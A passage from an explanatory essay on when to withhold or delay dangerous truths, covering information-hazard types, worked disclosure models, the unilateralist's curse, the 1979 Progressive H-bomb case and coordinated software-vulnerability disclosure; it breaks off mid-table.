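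Officials often have to admit uncertainty, which is different from admitting bad news. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. They gave people facts on subjects such as immigration and global warming, with or without a statement of how uncertain the figures were. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly. Most of the fall came when the uncertainty was put into words, as in "there is some uncertainty around this figure", rather than shown as a numerical range.

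An official can therefore give a range without much fear of losing the public's trust. Parents reading about a side effect in children may react differently, because they may have to make an urgent decision about their own family, which an immigration figure rarely requires.

### Compliance now and trust later

If disclosing a vaccine's side effect reduces vaccinations today but builds trust, an official has to estimate how much that trust will raise uptake later. Suppose, using invented numbers, that disclosure lowers uptake by 5 percentage points. If she hides the side effect and people find out, uptake falls by 4 points in each of the next three campaigns, or 12 points in all. Hiding it then produces more vaccinations over the four campaigns only if the chance of discovery is below 5 in 12, or about 42%. The size of the drop after discovery matters most, and nobody has measured it.

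The sum also leaves out timing and consent. Someone who dies because she wasn't vaccinated this year gains nothing from higher uptake later, so an official facing a deadly outbreak may reasonably give more weight to the present. But a patient who agrees to an injection without hearing about a known side effect hasn't really agreed to that risk, even if nobody ever discovers the omission. A doctor who wants her patients' consent therefore can't decide whether to mention the side effect purely by how it would affect uptake.

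None of these experiments tested Godwin's prediction that people will be furious when they discover that someone withheld the truth from them. Petersen and colleagues' participants read a vague description and immediately said how much they trusted the authorities, without first learning which drawback the description had left out. Their lower trust was a response to vagueness they could see, whereas people don't notice a successful concealment at the time.

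Vohs and Schooler told students about a faulty program and an urgent meeting, both invented, and explained the truth to them afterwards. They could then have asked whether the students would believe the next psychologist, but they reported no such question.

A direct test wouldn't be difficult to design. Researchers could give two groups the same reassuring leaflet about an invented medicine, and a third group a leaflet that described its side effect. A month later, they could tell one of the first two groups that the company had known about the side effect all along, and the other that the company had only just discovered it. If trust fell much further in the group told of the concealment, the difference would show how much harm the concealment did, separately from the bad news itself. A fourth group's leaflet could say that some safety results were still under review and give a date for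 publishing them, to test whether people forgive a delay more easily when they know about it in advance.

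## How true information enables harm, and when delay helps

A health official who mentions a side effect has to guess how people will react. An engineer who knows how to open a gun safe without its code can predict well enough what a burglar would do with her report, but she is less sure whether he would discover the method without it and how soon someone could build a better latch.

### Six ways to pass on a hazard

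Bostrom sorts information hazards into six types by how the information passes from one person to another. In a data hazard, the danger lies in specific details, such as a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon or the four digits that open a bicycle lock. The idea that a fission reaction could make a bomb is an idea hazard, because it is dangerous even without such details.

An attention hazard arises when someone points out information that is useful for doing harm but already public. There are many ways to do harm, so an attacker has to search for the effective ones, and anyone who highlights them shortens the search. A burglar could find the streets with broken lamps by walking around, but a neighbourhood newsletter that lists them saves him time. Defenders easily make this mistake, because the better they focus on their worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy.

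The remaining three depend less on what a message states. A template hazard is a bad example that people copy, often without noticing, which is why Bostrom suggests that anyone who wants to write well should avoid reading too much trash. A signalling hazard comes from what a statement or action reveals about the person behind it. Good researchers may avoid a subject that attracts crackpots for fear of being mistaken for one, which leaves nobody competent studying it.

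Acting on secret information can also reveal that you have it. PentesterLab (2026), a security-training company, recalls that the Allies couldn't act on everything they learned from reading Germany's Enigma messages in the Second World War. If every convoy had avoided every submarine, the Germans would have realized that someone had broken the code.

An evocation hazard depends on how vividly someone describes a thing. A recovering alcoholic may read the name of a wine on a price list without wanting a drink, but a vivid description of its taste could lead him to buy a bottle.

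A single report on the safe could create most of these hazards. The measurements are data, the explanation of why the latch gives way is an idea, and naming this model out of hundreds draws attention to it. If the engineer also includes a video of herself opening it in ten seconds, some viewers will want to try it. She can remove one hazard without removing the others, so she needs to know which ones would help a burglar.

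### Deleting the details

Redaction deals only with data hazards. If the engineer blacks out every measurement but explains why the latch gives way, a burglar who understands locks can measure a safe himself. If the engineer deletes the explanation too, the burglar still knows that there is a way in. Similarly, once a country had exploded a nuclear bomb, every other government knew that it could be done, and deleting figures from physics papers couldn't hide that fact.

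What she should delete depends on which part is hardest to find. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, compare dangerous projects to puzzles. One piece is less hazardous when many others are still missing, and the worst piece to give away is the one hardest to discover. That piece might be a knack for carrying out a technique, which scientists seldom write down, rather than an experimental result. Anyone with a ruler could get the measurements in the engineer's report, even though they look like its most technical part.

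Lewis and colleagues add that information is especially hazardous when it makes up for something attackers lack, such as money or equipment. They also recommend forecasting how the hazard will change, since a technique that only a few laboratories can afford may soon be cheap. A redaction that protects people today could be useless in ten years, when the original report will be widely available.

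### When secrecy draws attention

Clumsy secrecy can also make things worse. In the 1980s Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban *Spycatcher*, a memoir by Peter Wright. Bostrom calls the book rather dull, but the attempted ban helped make it a bestseller. He argues that an adversary who notices someone concealing an idea may infer that it is valuable and put more effort into it.

Starting to hide something late is particularly risky. Lewis and colleagues point out that when scientists argue in the newspapers over whether a journal should print a paper, they publicize its contents and show attackers which methods the experts fear most. Public alarm can reveal those fears even when nobody is hiding anything. They report that when Western powers renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan concluded that those powers thought the weapons were useful and developed its own.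 Later, American worries about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to start a bioweapons programme. Neither case shows that governments should have kept quiet, because bans and public warnings can also prevent attacks, but both had a harmful effect that the people behind them don't seem to have expected.

This is a problem for anyone who follows Godwin's advice to admit that they are withholding something. When the engineer announces that she will publish the method in June, burglars learn that there is a method. Her announcement reveals less if withholding is routine. If a safety agency leaves technical details out of every report for six months, a burglar can't tell from the missing details in one report that the agency is hiding anything special.

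### A label that fits almost anything

Bostrom concludes that information hazards are "ubiquitous, potentially serious, and often non-obvious". His catalogue ranges from bomb designs to football results, so an official who wants to hide something can probably find a category that covers it.

Schneier (2004), in *The Non-Security of Secrecy*, gives the example of American telephone companies, which had to report large disruptions to the Federal Communications Commission. The commission wanted to extend the rule to high-speed data lines and wireless networks. The Department of Homeland Security urged regulators to keep the reports secret, fearing that they would give terrorists a "virtual road map" to critical infrastructure. A list of outages may well be an attention hazard, but it would also show customers which companies' networks keep failing, and those companies had an obvious interest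 in hiding that. Schneier, a security specialist, thinks secrecy usually contributes only to a false sense of security.

Economic incentives give us a reason to expect too much secrecy. Peter Swire, a law professor, worked on computer security in the Clinton administration. His draft paper *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001) argues that companies with monopoly power are likely to hide more about their systems than is good for society, and that government agencies have strong incentives to do the same because they face no market test. An agency gets the blame if someone exploits a flaw it published, but hardly anyone notices the improvements that secrecy prevented.

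Bostrom himself is cautious about secrecy. He notes that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and he cites Kantrowitz's argument that even a country concerned only with military strength does better by being open, at least in peacetime. He also says that even after counting all the hazards of information, people may still invest too little in finding and spreading it. One of the best reasons for an uncompromising commitment to free inquiry may even be an information hazard, namely that allowing convenient exceptions could weaken fragile norms of truthfulness.

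The label is still useful if the person applying it has to say who would use the information, for what, and how much it would add to what that user could already find. Lewis and colleagues make this last point a condition for calling information high-risk. By that test, the Department of Homeland Security would have had to show that a saboteur could learn something important from outage reports that he couldn't learn from news stories and maps.

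They also say that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating a danger tends to do more harm than overestimating it. An official could abuse this advice by staying uncertain for as long as he likes. But they add that information that clarifies the hazard is very valuable, so anyone who cites uncertainty should be trying to reduce it.

### Hidden pits and repeated attacks

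Programmers say that there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers say that loose lips sink ships. In 2004 Swire tried to explain when each is right. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, which summarizes his article, he asks how much attackers and defenders would each benefit from disclosure.

Disclosure can help defenders a lot or a little, and attackers a lot or a little, so there are four cases. The programmers' slogan fits cases where disclosure helps defenders a lot and attackers very little, and the soldiers' slogan fits the reverse. Sometimes disclosure helps both sides a lot, as when a bank discovers a new kind of fraud, so it makes sense to tell the other banks but not the public. If everybody already knows the information, publishing it does little for either side.

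The two professions face different kinds of attack. Swire imagines a householder who digs a pit in the path, puts a stake in it and covers it with leaves. The pit works well against the first trespasser, but if he survives, or a friend sees him fall, others will hear about it and walk round it. The householder can dig more pits, or move them at random between attacks, so that each attack is like a first one. A hidden camera works for longer, because intruders can come and go without finding out where it is.

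Attackers can easily try to break into firewalls, popular software and encryption again and again, and tell one another what they learn. Similarly, a thief can buy a gun safe and fail to open it a hundred times in his garage without being arrested. Secrecy gives more protection to the guard's route through a particular museum, since a thief who guesses wrong may not get a second chance.

*Security by Obscurity*, a post from CITP, a technology-policy centre at Princeton, replies that programmers keep secrets too but choose them carefully. They try to rely on a secret key rather than a secret design, because a key is easy to change and they can calculate how long it would take to guess. The owner of a gun safe can change a leaked code in a minute, but if a flaw in the latch leaks, every safe of that model is at risk. Soldiers often don't have that choice. A navy can't encrypt a troopship, so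 it has to hide the route. An engineer who delays publication relies on a secret design, the weaker kind of secret, and should try not to rely on it for long.

Swire didn't think the programmers' slogan was always right even for software. It assumes that disclosure gives attackers little help, leads to better defences and spreads those defences to other people who need them, and any of these assumptions can be false. He concluded that disclosure does most good when there are many users, no way to reach only the friendly ones and nobody who can order them all to act. An army can quietly tell every base to replace a lock, but the maker of a gun safe may need a public announcement to reach second-hand owners who aren't on its list.

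### Who would learn something they could use

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) gives a more detailed account, written to help AI researchers decide what to publish. It starts with how much attackers would know without the publication, from their own discoveries or from other attackers. Publication adds little if they would soon have had the information anyway.

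Attackers also have to be able to use what they read. Some publications contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without money, equipment and much more knowledge. The people who gain most are therefore skilled enough to use the information but not skilled enough to have found it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". A master safe-breaker may already know the engineer's trick, and a clumsy thief may not manage it even with instructions, so the engineer should worry most about thieves in between. How skilled they need to be depends on what she publishes, and a film showing every step would let thieves with hardly any skill use the trick.

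Lewis and colleagues draw a similar conclusion for biology. Scientists can share easily discovered hazards widely if the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, since those attackers probably know them already. But if there are many unsophisticated attackers, publishing even an easy discovery can be risky, because many of them would never have made it. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging the risk by the most capable attackers alone. People who favour publication often argue that a hostile government could make the discovery anyway, but less capable attackers may not be able to.

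They are also unpersuaded by the argument that another group will soon publish the same result. They think researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. That is a good rule for groups all waiting for one another to go first. But it can't protect anyone once a rival has published, and an engineer deciding how long to wait still has to consider how soon that might happen.

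The same questions apply to defenders. If there is only one obvious way to misuse something, they have probably thought of it and learn nothing from a warning. But if a system has many hidden faults, news of any one of them is useful. The value of an announcement also depends on how many people would then work on a solution, whether one exists, and how hard it would be to get everyone to adopt it.

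Fields differ most on these last points. Programmers can often fix a flaw within weeks and send the correction to users automatically. Locks are much harder to fix. In 2003 a computer-security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and wrote that no simple and completely effective remedy existed short of giving up master keys. Fixing the flaw would have meant changing locks by hand in hotels and offices all over the world. Locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility.

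For some dangers, knowing how to attack barely helps with defense. A blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a bunker, so publishing such designs in the 1960s would mostly have helped countries like India and Pakistan destroy each other's cities. In other cases, attackers exploit something people would hate to give up. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. This worked because people recognize one another by voice, and there is no quick way to stop people from doing that.

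Scientists who found what they took to be a new botulinum toxin withheld its genetic sequence because no antitoxin existed yet. That made the toxin harder to misuse, but it also left fewer laboratories able to work on an antitoxin. Lewis and colleagues point out that threats can also arise naturally, so details of a flu mutation that would help a terrorist make the virus would also help doctors spot it in birds. They recommend whatever form of disclosure gives good actors the greatest advantage over bad ones, such as checking who gets access or publishing a finding without spelling out how to misuse it.

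These tests concern security only. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave out the other benefits of publishing science, which could outweigh a loss of security.

### A worked example

Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) called Swire's model "semi-mathematical" because it ranks each factor only as high or low. Invented numbers can illustrate how the factors combine, but they are not estimates for any real safe.

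Suppose thieves rediscover the engineer's trick at a constant rate of 0.5 a year, so they take two years on average and have a 39% chance of finding it in the first year. If she publishes everything, locksmiths everywhere work on the problem, and every safe has a new latch after one year. If she tells only the maker and a few specialists, this takes two years. If she tells nobody, work on the latch starts only when burglaries reveal the trick, and then takes a year.

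The harm depends on exposure, which is how long thieves know the trick before owners have the new latch. If she publishes, exposure is one year.

If she tells only selected defenders, the chance that thieves still haven't found the trick after t years is e^(−0.5t). Adding up this chance over the two years gives the expected time before either the thieves or the latch gets there first:

(1 − e^(−0.5×2)) / 0.5 = 1.26 years

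The expected exposure is the remaining 0.74 years. Telling a few people is therefore better than publishing, even though the latch takes twice as long, because there is a 37% chance that thieves don't find the trick in time, in which case exposure is zero.

But one of the specialists might talk. If leaks to thieves happen at a rate of 0.25 a year, the combined rate is 0.75 a year. The expected time until thieves learn the secret or the latch arrives then falls to 1.04 years, and exposure rises to 0.96 years, which removes most of the advantage over publishing.

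| What the engineer does | When the latch arrives | Expected exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes everything | After 1 year | 1 year, starting now |
| Tells selected defenders, with no leaks | After 2 years | 0.74 years |
| Tells selected defenders, with leaks at 0.25 a year | After 2 years | 0.96 years |
| Tells nobody | 1 year after rediscovery | 1 year, starting after 2 years on average |

Telling nobody delays the year of exposure by two years on average but doesn't shorten it. Owners may welcome the delay, but their children will be just as much at risk when it ends.

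The figures assume that the latch arrives on the same date even if the trick leaks, that each year of exposure does equal harm, and that nothing is lost while the trick is secret. The last assumption is false if rival makers could have checked their own latches. When the options are as close as 0.96 and 1, even a small loss of this kind would favour publishing.

### What would change the answer

Publishing is better if the leak rate exceeds about 0.3 a year. That rate may also rise over time. Bostrom suggests that a country's military secrets might leak faster the further ahead of its enemies it gets, and a trick that becomes more valuable as more of the safes are sold could also leak faster. But some leaks can be worth accepting to get a fix sooner. If the engineer brings in more specialists, who raise the leak rate from zero to 0.25 a year but get the latch ready in 18 months instead of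 two years, exposure falls from 0.74 to 0.60 years.

The timescale makes an even bigger difference. Suppose the latch takes one month if she publishes and two if she tells only selected defenders, with the same rate of rediscovery and no leaks. Publishing then exposes owners for a month, while telling selected defenders exposes them for about two and a half days on average. If the two times are 10 and 20 years instead, publishing exposes owners for 10 years and telling selected defenders exposes them for 18, because thieves will almost certainly find the trick early on. Delay is therefore most valuable when defenders can finish quickly, and keeping a secret for decades needs a much better argument than keeping it for six weeks.

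The engineer could also publish as soon as she notices a leak. If she notices it at once, and the latch then arrives within a year or on its original date, whichever is sooner, exposure with leaks falls from 0.96 to 0.67 years. Whatever the leak rate, telling selected defenders first is then better than publishing from the start. But thieves have good reason to hide what they know, so she might not notice for months.

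Telling nobody looks worse for the same reason. If thieves use the trick for six months before anyone works out how they are getting in, telling nobody leads to a year and a half of exposure. It looks better if the danger will pass by itself. If every safe of this model will be scrapped in three years, telling nobody gives an expected exposure of 0.71 years, slightly less than telling selected defenders, because thieves may not discover the trick before the safes are gone.

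Assuming that every year of exposure is equally harmful probably makes publication look better than it is. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares attacks on software flaws after full and limited disclosure. Under full disclosure, the risk of a first attack was higher, and attacks spread faster and reached more of their possible targets. If publishing the safe trick doubled the yearly harm, it would do as much damage as two ordinary years of exposure. Telling selected defenders could never do more damage than that, because the latch arrives after two years even if the trick leaks on the first day.

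But publication also warns owners, who can move their guns. The engineer could give them the warning without the method, though more thieves might then look for it. Suppose the warning doubles the rate of rediscovery to 1 a year and the latch still takes two years, with no leaks. Exposure rises to 1.14 years, but if half the owners move their guns, the harm equals that of 0.57 ordinary years, less than the earlier 0.74. Publishing everything would warn the same owners and cut the harm from full publication from 1 year to 0.5. The warning alone would still do less harm if a published method did at least 14% more damage a year than one that thieves had found for themselves.

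## Who may decide to withhold

The engineer's calculation about the gun safe depends on her guesses about how soon thieves will find the trick and how soon the maker will have a new latch. If a colleague helped her test the safe, he will have his own guesses. If those guesses favour publication, he can put the method online tonight, even if she disagrees.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV while working on a vaccine. Publishing the discovery might help someone build a weapon, but it might also help people prepare defences. Most of the group think publishing is too risky. One disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

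### The most optimistic person decides

Suppose that publishing really would do harm, with a value of −1 on a scale where 0 means it makes no difference. Each scientist estimates this value honestly and independently, with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1. A scientist will wrongly favour publishing if the error is greater than +1, which happens about 16% of the time (more exactly, 15.9%). The secret survives only if nobody makes this mistake, so with N scientists the chance that at least one publishes is

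1 − 0.841^N

That chance is 58% for five scientists and 82% for ten. None of them is selfish or careless, and their estimates are correct on average, but the scientist with the highest estimate decides what happens. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, after the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates a painting's value wins it and pays too much.

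The curse also applies to decisions that don't involve secrets. In 1859 many people could have released rabbits in Australia, which had almost none in the wild. Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, thought a few would do little harm and had a dozen or two sent from England. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

### How a group can hold back

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could each act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, by just enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse.

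Researchers deciding whether to withhold a discovery can start by sharing their data and reasons. But two laboratories that make the same discovery may not know about each other, and asking around could reveal it. Researchers can also still disagree after hearing all the evidence and arguments.

Scientists who can't talk to one another can still be more cautious, much as a sensible bidder offers less than she thinks the painting is worth. Under the paper's assumptions, including that publication is as likely to do good as harm, each scientist in a group of four should publish only if they estimate its value at more than 1. If the true value is −1, this rule cuts the chance of publication from 50% to 9%. If the true value is +1, the chance that somebody publishes is still 94%. These results require all four to follow the rule. If one of them publishes whenever he thinks it would do any good,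 the chance of a harmful release rises to 21%.

A group can also settle who decides, and its members can still disagree as long as they comply. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the curse, but nobody would accept it. Deferring to an existing law or holding a majority vote is more realistic. A scientist who can't arrange a vote can try to predict its result.

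Deciding who should vote is harder. Limiting the vote to those able to publish excludes everyone who would catch the virus. It also excludes any scientist who thought the research too dangerous to begin, which tilts the vote towards publication. But outsiders can't judge the discovery without learning what it is. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) suggest that the experts imagine how outsiders would vote if they knew. This is better than ignoring outsiders, but the experts will probably imagine that most people agree with them.

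### When everyone makes the same mistake

The figures so far assume that the scientists' errors are independent, but the scientists may all have read the same flawed paper. The table shows the chance that five scientists release something with a value of −1 when their errors are independent, and when half the variance in each scientist's error comes from a shared source.

| How the five decide | Independent errors | Half the variance shared |
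|---|---|---|
| Anyone may publish | 58% | 41% |
| One person decides for all | 16% | 16% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 11% |
| They average their estimates | 1% | 10% |

The curse is milder when people tend to make the same errors, because five people who think alike are less likely to include one extreme optimist. But shared errors also make voting less useful. If all five made exactly the same error, every figure in the table would be 16%, and a unanimous vote would be no more reliable than one person's opinion. Condorcet showed in 1785 that large groups can judge better than individuals, but his theorem requires voters' errors to be at least partly independent. Scientists should therefore pool their data but write down their own conclusions before they hear anyone else's.

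A shared bias is different because it pushes everyone's estimates in the same direction. If all five overestimate the value of publishing by half a unit, the chance that somebody publishes rises from 58% to 84%. If they all underestimate it by half a unit, the chance falls to 29%. A bias towards silence can therefore offset the unilateralist's curse, and a group already biased that way may do worse if it also adopts the principle of conformity.

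### When one person can block a release

The curse also works in reverse, when any one person can block publication. Suppose publication would have a value of +1, but all five scientists have to agree to it. If each has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, the chance that at least one blocks it is 58%. In a Norse myth that Bostrom and colleagues retell, the goddess of the underworld promises to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. One giantess refuses, so he stays dead.

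A health agency that lets every department veto a warning will suppress many useful warnings. Vetoes are easier to defend for a paper on weapon design, because the group can reconsider a blocked paper later but can't recall a published one. That defence works only if somebody does reconsider the blocked paper.

The principle of conformity also seems to imply that Daniel Ellsberg was wrong to leak the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American decision-making in the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought that leaking them would do more harm than good, so Ellsberg would have lost a vote among them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that he might have won a vote that included the public. That may be true, but then the result depends on who gets to vote, and the officials with access would have been unlikely to include the public.

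They also admit that it is unclear whether the principle would have made history go better, since so much progress came from people their contemporaries opposed. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* takes this as a concession that the historical record is against them. But people may remember the successful mavericks better than those who did damage. Scholars may also once have been so deferential that the curse helped by making them bolder. Neither explanation shows whether a particular group today is too bold or too timid, so the group has to look at its own incentives.

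### What the keepers of a secret gain

The scientists in the model want only what is best for everyone, but in practice people who keep secrets may also want to protect their sales or, as Kantrowitz warned, their status and power.

Sissela Bok's *Secrets* (1982) treats secrecy as both necessary and dangerous. Lee, in *Bok*, quotes her argument that people need some control over secrecy to protect their identity, plans, actions and property, and that without any such control they could be neither sane nor free. These are good reasons to let someone keep a diary or an unfinished novel private, but much weaker reasons to let a company hide a flaw in a gun safe.

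Bok also warned that secret practices "tend to spread and invite abuse" (quoted in Kirkus Reviews). An official who hides one fact soon has to hide others that would reveal it. In 1978, for example, a congressman sent the US Department of Energy questions about plutonium production on behalf of a journalist, and the department classified the questions.

In *Restricted Data*, the historian Alex Wellerstein describes how nuclear secrecy spread. According to a review by Braut-Hegghammer, it began with scientists who chose to keep quiet, and it kept expanding after the Second World War. The physicist Joseph Rotblat was one of them. In 1939 he realized that uranium could produce an enormously powerful explosion, and he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and told colleagues, which set off Britain's own project. He later concluded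 that he had overestimated the German threat.

Voluntary silence lasts only while everyone involved judges it right, so governments had a reason to replace it with law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called "restricted data". D’Agostino (2021) explains that this category rests on the idea that the bomb is so exceptional a threat that keeping it secret requires separate legal treatment. The category also covers what private citizens work out for themselves. According to Secrecy News' *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021), the government had most recently classified privately generated information in 2001.

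Secrecy on this scale also stops people from correcting mistakes. In 1953 newspapers announced that the Soviet Union had tested a hydrogen bomb. It was a fission bomb with a boosted yield, but American scientists who knew this weren't allowed to tell the public. A false belief about an enemy's weapons can affect what voters are willing to spend or risk.

### The *Progressive* case

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a left-wing American monthly, planned to print an article called "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It". The author, Howard Morland, was a freelance journalist with an economics degree and no security clearance. He had spent six months reading, visiting weapons plants and interviewing employees to figure out how a hydrogen bomb works. He and his editors wanted to show that secrecy kept the public out of decisions about nuclear weapons without protecting the country.

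The editors sent a draft to the Department of Energy. According to *The H-Bomb Case*, they then rejected the government's offer to rewrite the article without the restricted data. The government went to court, and federal judge Robert Warren temporarily banned publication on 9 March. Later that month he replaced this with a preliminary injunction, to last while the case continued.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Warren (1979) accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but he thought the magazine's article might help a medium-sized country get one sooner by skipping some "blind alleys". The magazine argued that the information was already public. Warren answered that some of it wasn't, and that picking out the relevant facts and asking the right questions had taken skill. To show how much one idea can matter, he described how French physicists in the 1930s left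 a basic feature of the chain reaction out of their equation, and other physicists took about a year to notice.

His main argument was what he called the "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the magazine would seriously damage press freedom, but people can repeal a bad law or correct a judge's mistake, whereas wrongly letting it publish could result in "thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

Warren was right that some mistakes are permanent, but he compared the worst outcomes without estimating how likely they were. Almost anything published about nuclear weapons could conceivably contribute to a nuclear war, so this argument could justify banning far more than Morland's article. A judge should also ask how much sooner another country would get the bomb if the article appeared, and how much that would increase the risk of war. Even a small increase might justify a ban, but without an estimate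 the judge can't know whether there would be any increase.

The injunction couldn't silence everyone else. Erwin Knoll, the magazine's editor, told MPR (1979) in June that a *Milwaukee Sentinel* reporter had spent a week in public libraries and written his own article on thermonuclear weapons. Knoll said he wasn't allowed to discuss the contents of Morland's article, which made the case hard to explain. Then Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby, wrote to a senator explaining what he had deduced from public sources. He had never seen Morland's article. The government got an order to stop a student newspaper in California from printing his letter, but the *Madison Press Connection* published it on 16 September.

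The government then dropped its case, and *The Progressive* printed the article in November. No appeal court decided whether the injunction had been lawful. Hansen had rediscovered the information in his letter, and its publication shows how the curse defeats a ban on one publisher, because several newspapers had copies and only one had to think that printing it was a good idea.

The government predicted that hydrogen bombs would spread, but experts disagree about whether any country has developed one since 1979. This is weak evidence against the forecast, because a country that saved a year by reading Morland's article would have had no reason to say so. Morland believed that the article contributed to a wave of anti-nuclear activism, which is just as hard to verify.

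The lawsuit itself may also have done some of the harm. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* asks whether the government leaked the secret by trying to suppress Morland's drawings. In April 1979 a group of government-funded scientists complained that official statements in the case had effectively confirmed his design. Without that confirmation, a foreign weapons designer would have had only an amateur's guess.

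### Publishing the rule but not the secret

Kant and Rawls wanted principles that people could state openly, which still allows particular facts to stay secret. If a safety agency announced its six-month delay, owners could argue about the length, and vote for politicians who would change it, without learning how to open anything. This partly solves the problem that outsiders can't vote on a secret they don't know.

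But the rule has to be narrow enough to be useful. The Atomic Energy Act was public, and its definition of restricted data included "all data" about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons that the government had not declassified. A reader of that definition still could not tell whether a journalist would break the law by combining a fact from an encyclopedia with another fact.

Publishing a rule also doesn't show whether officials are applying it properly. Warren held some of the *Progressive* hearings in private. Morland and the editors declined security clearances because they would have had to promise not to publish. Their lawyers accepted clearances but couldn't tell their clients what they had heard.

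Warren saw "no plausible reason" why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy. That seems right for most questions, such as whether to sign a test-ban treaty. Even Ellsberg told Morland that weapon designs should stay secret. But Knoll was also arguing that the secrecy system didn't work, and the technical details mattered to that debate because the best proof was an amateur's correct description of what the system was supposed to hide.

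An agency could test the system without publishing the content by asking scientists who don't know the secret to reconstruct it from public libraries, and then announcing only whether they had succeeded. George Rathjens, a professor at MIT, had for years challenged his students to design a hydrogen bomb, and none had managed it. When he saw Morland's draft, he urged the magazine not to publish it and then sent it to the Department of Energy. A drawback of such a test is that announcing the scientists' success would encourage other people to try.

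### Four checks on withholding

A public rule could guard against different failures by requiring anyone who withholds a dangerous truth to state what condition would make society ready for it, set an expiry date, submit to review by someone with no stake in the decision, and keep a record that the public can read later.

Stating a readiness condition stops people from inventing a new reason for silence when the old one no longer applies. If the engineer writes that she is waiting for a new latch, she can't decide after it arrives that the public is too nervous. Nobody could name a countermeasure that would make the hydrogen bomb's design safe to publish, and having to admit this would at least have shown that the government wanted permanent secrecy rather than a delay. But stating a condition doesn't ensure that anyone works to meet it. The maker can keep the secret by never finishing the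 latch if it wants to avoid the cost of a recall.

An expiry date deals with that kind of stalling, and with secrets that remain only because nobody has reconsidered them for years. But the danger may outlast the date. The United States had exploded its first hydrogen bomb 26 years before Warren's ruling, so a 25-year limit would have released the design before Morland wrote his article. It would be safer to let the agency renew the secrecy if it gives new reasons in writing. Busy officials may then copy the previous reasons, but that would be harder if someone else had to approve each renewal.

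A reviewer without a stake can catch an official who is protecting his own reputation. Warren heard the *Progressive* case because the local judge, a friend of the magazine, had stepped aside. But Warren was not a physicist, and he had to choose between contradictory sworn statements from experts. He refused to appoint his own panel because he thought it would only add more opinions. Most people who understood the bomb worked for the government that wanted it kept secret, though one weapons designer, Ray Kidder, disputed the government's claims. Reviewers of papers on H5N1 bird flu faced a similar shortage of independent experts, and so does anyone checking an AI company's judgement of its own model.

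A reviewer should at least hear the case for publishing from someone as well informed as the people who oppose it. The reviewer is also one more person who could leak the secret. If the reviewer and the official must both approve a release, either can block it, and with the earlier figures, the chance of wrongly blocking a release worth +1 rises from 16% to 29%. Letting the reviewer order a release over the official's objection would be better, though a mistake by the reviewer could then release something dangerous.

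A record that opens later can't help anyone who was harmed in the meantime. It mainly makes officials think about how their reasons will look, and lets others compare their forecasts with what happened. The Secretaries of State and Defense both told Judge Warren that publication would help hydrogen bombs spread. One such forecast tells us little, but if fifty sealed files predicted disaster and no disaster followed when the secrets came out, the next official to predict one would deserve less trust. Officials may leave their worst reasons out of the file, so the rule should require them to write it when they decide, before they know the outcome.

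All four checks fail if officials conceal the secret from the reviewer as well. New Statesman's *Reviewing politics* (2013) describes the political scientist Rahul Sagar's view that we can't rely on institutions to "watch the watchers" and need whistleblowers. But relying on whistleblowers brings back the unilateralist's curse, because if hundreds of officials know a secret, the one most convinced that it should come out will decide.

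Sagar prefers whistleblowers who give their names to anonymous leakers. Having to give a name reduces the unilateralist's curse, because someone who must risk his career will probably speak only if he is sure it would do a lot of good. But an official with children and a mortgage may then keep quiet about something everyone ought to know. A law that protected named whistleblowers who went to an independent reviewer first would make it easier for that official to speak, and would give someone else a chance to catch any mistake before he published it.

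## Software flaws and the timed release of their details

Someone who finds a flaw in a widely used program is in much the same position as the engineer with the gun safe. The countermeasure is a patch, a correction to the code from the vendor (the company or volunteers responsible for the program). The details become much safer to publish once users have installed the patch. Because this readiness condition is unusually definite, staged disclosure should be at least as likely to work for software flaws as for any other dangerous information.

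### The steps of coordinated disclosure

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately to the vendor, the vendor writes a patch, and the public hears about the flaw afterwards. Many researchers also set a deadline, after which they publish whether or not there is a patch.

The best-known deadline belongs to Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products. From 2021 until November 2026, it gave vendors 90 days to release a patch. If a vendor met this deadline, the team waited 30 days after the patch before publishing technical details. Willis (2021) explained that the wait gave users time to install the patch. In an example from Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a vendor releases its patch on day 47 and the team publishes the details on day 77. If a vendor had no patch by day 90, the team usually published the details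 that day, although a vendor that had nearly finished could ask for 14 more days. The deadline was seven days if attackers were already using the flaw.

Each step helps defenders and attackers in different ways.

| Step | What defenders gain | What attackers gain |
|---|---|---|
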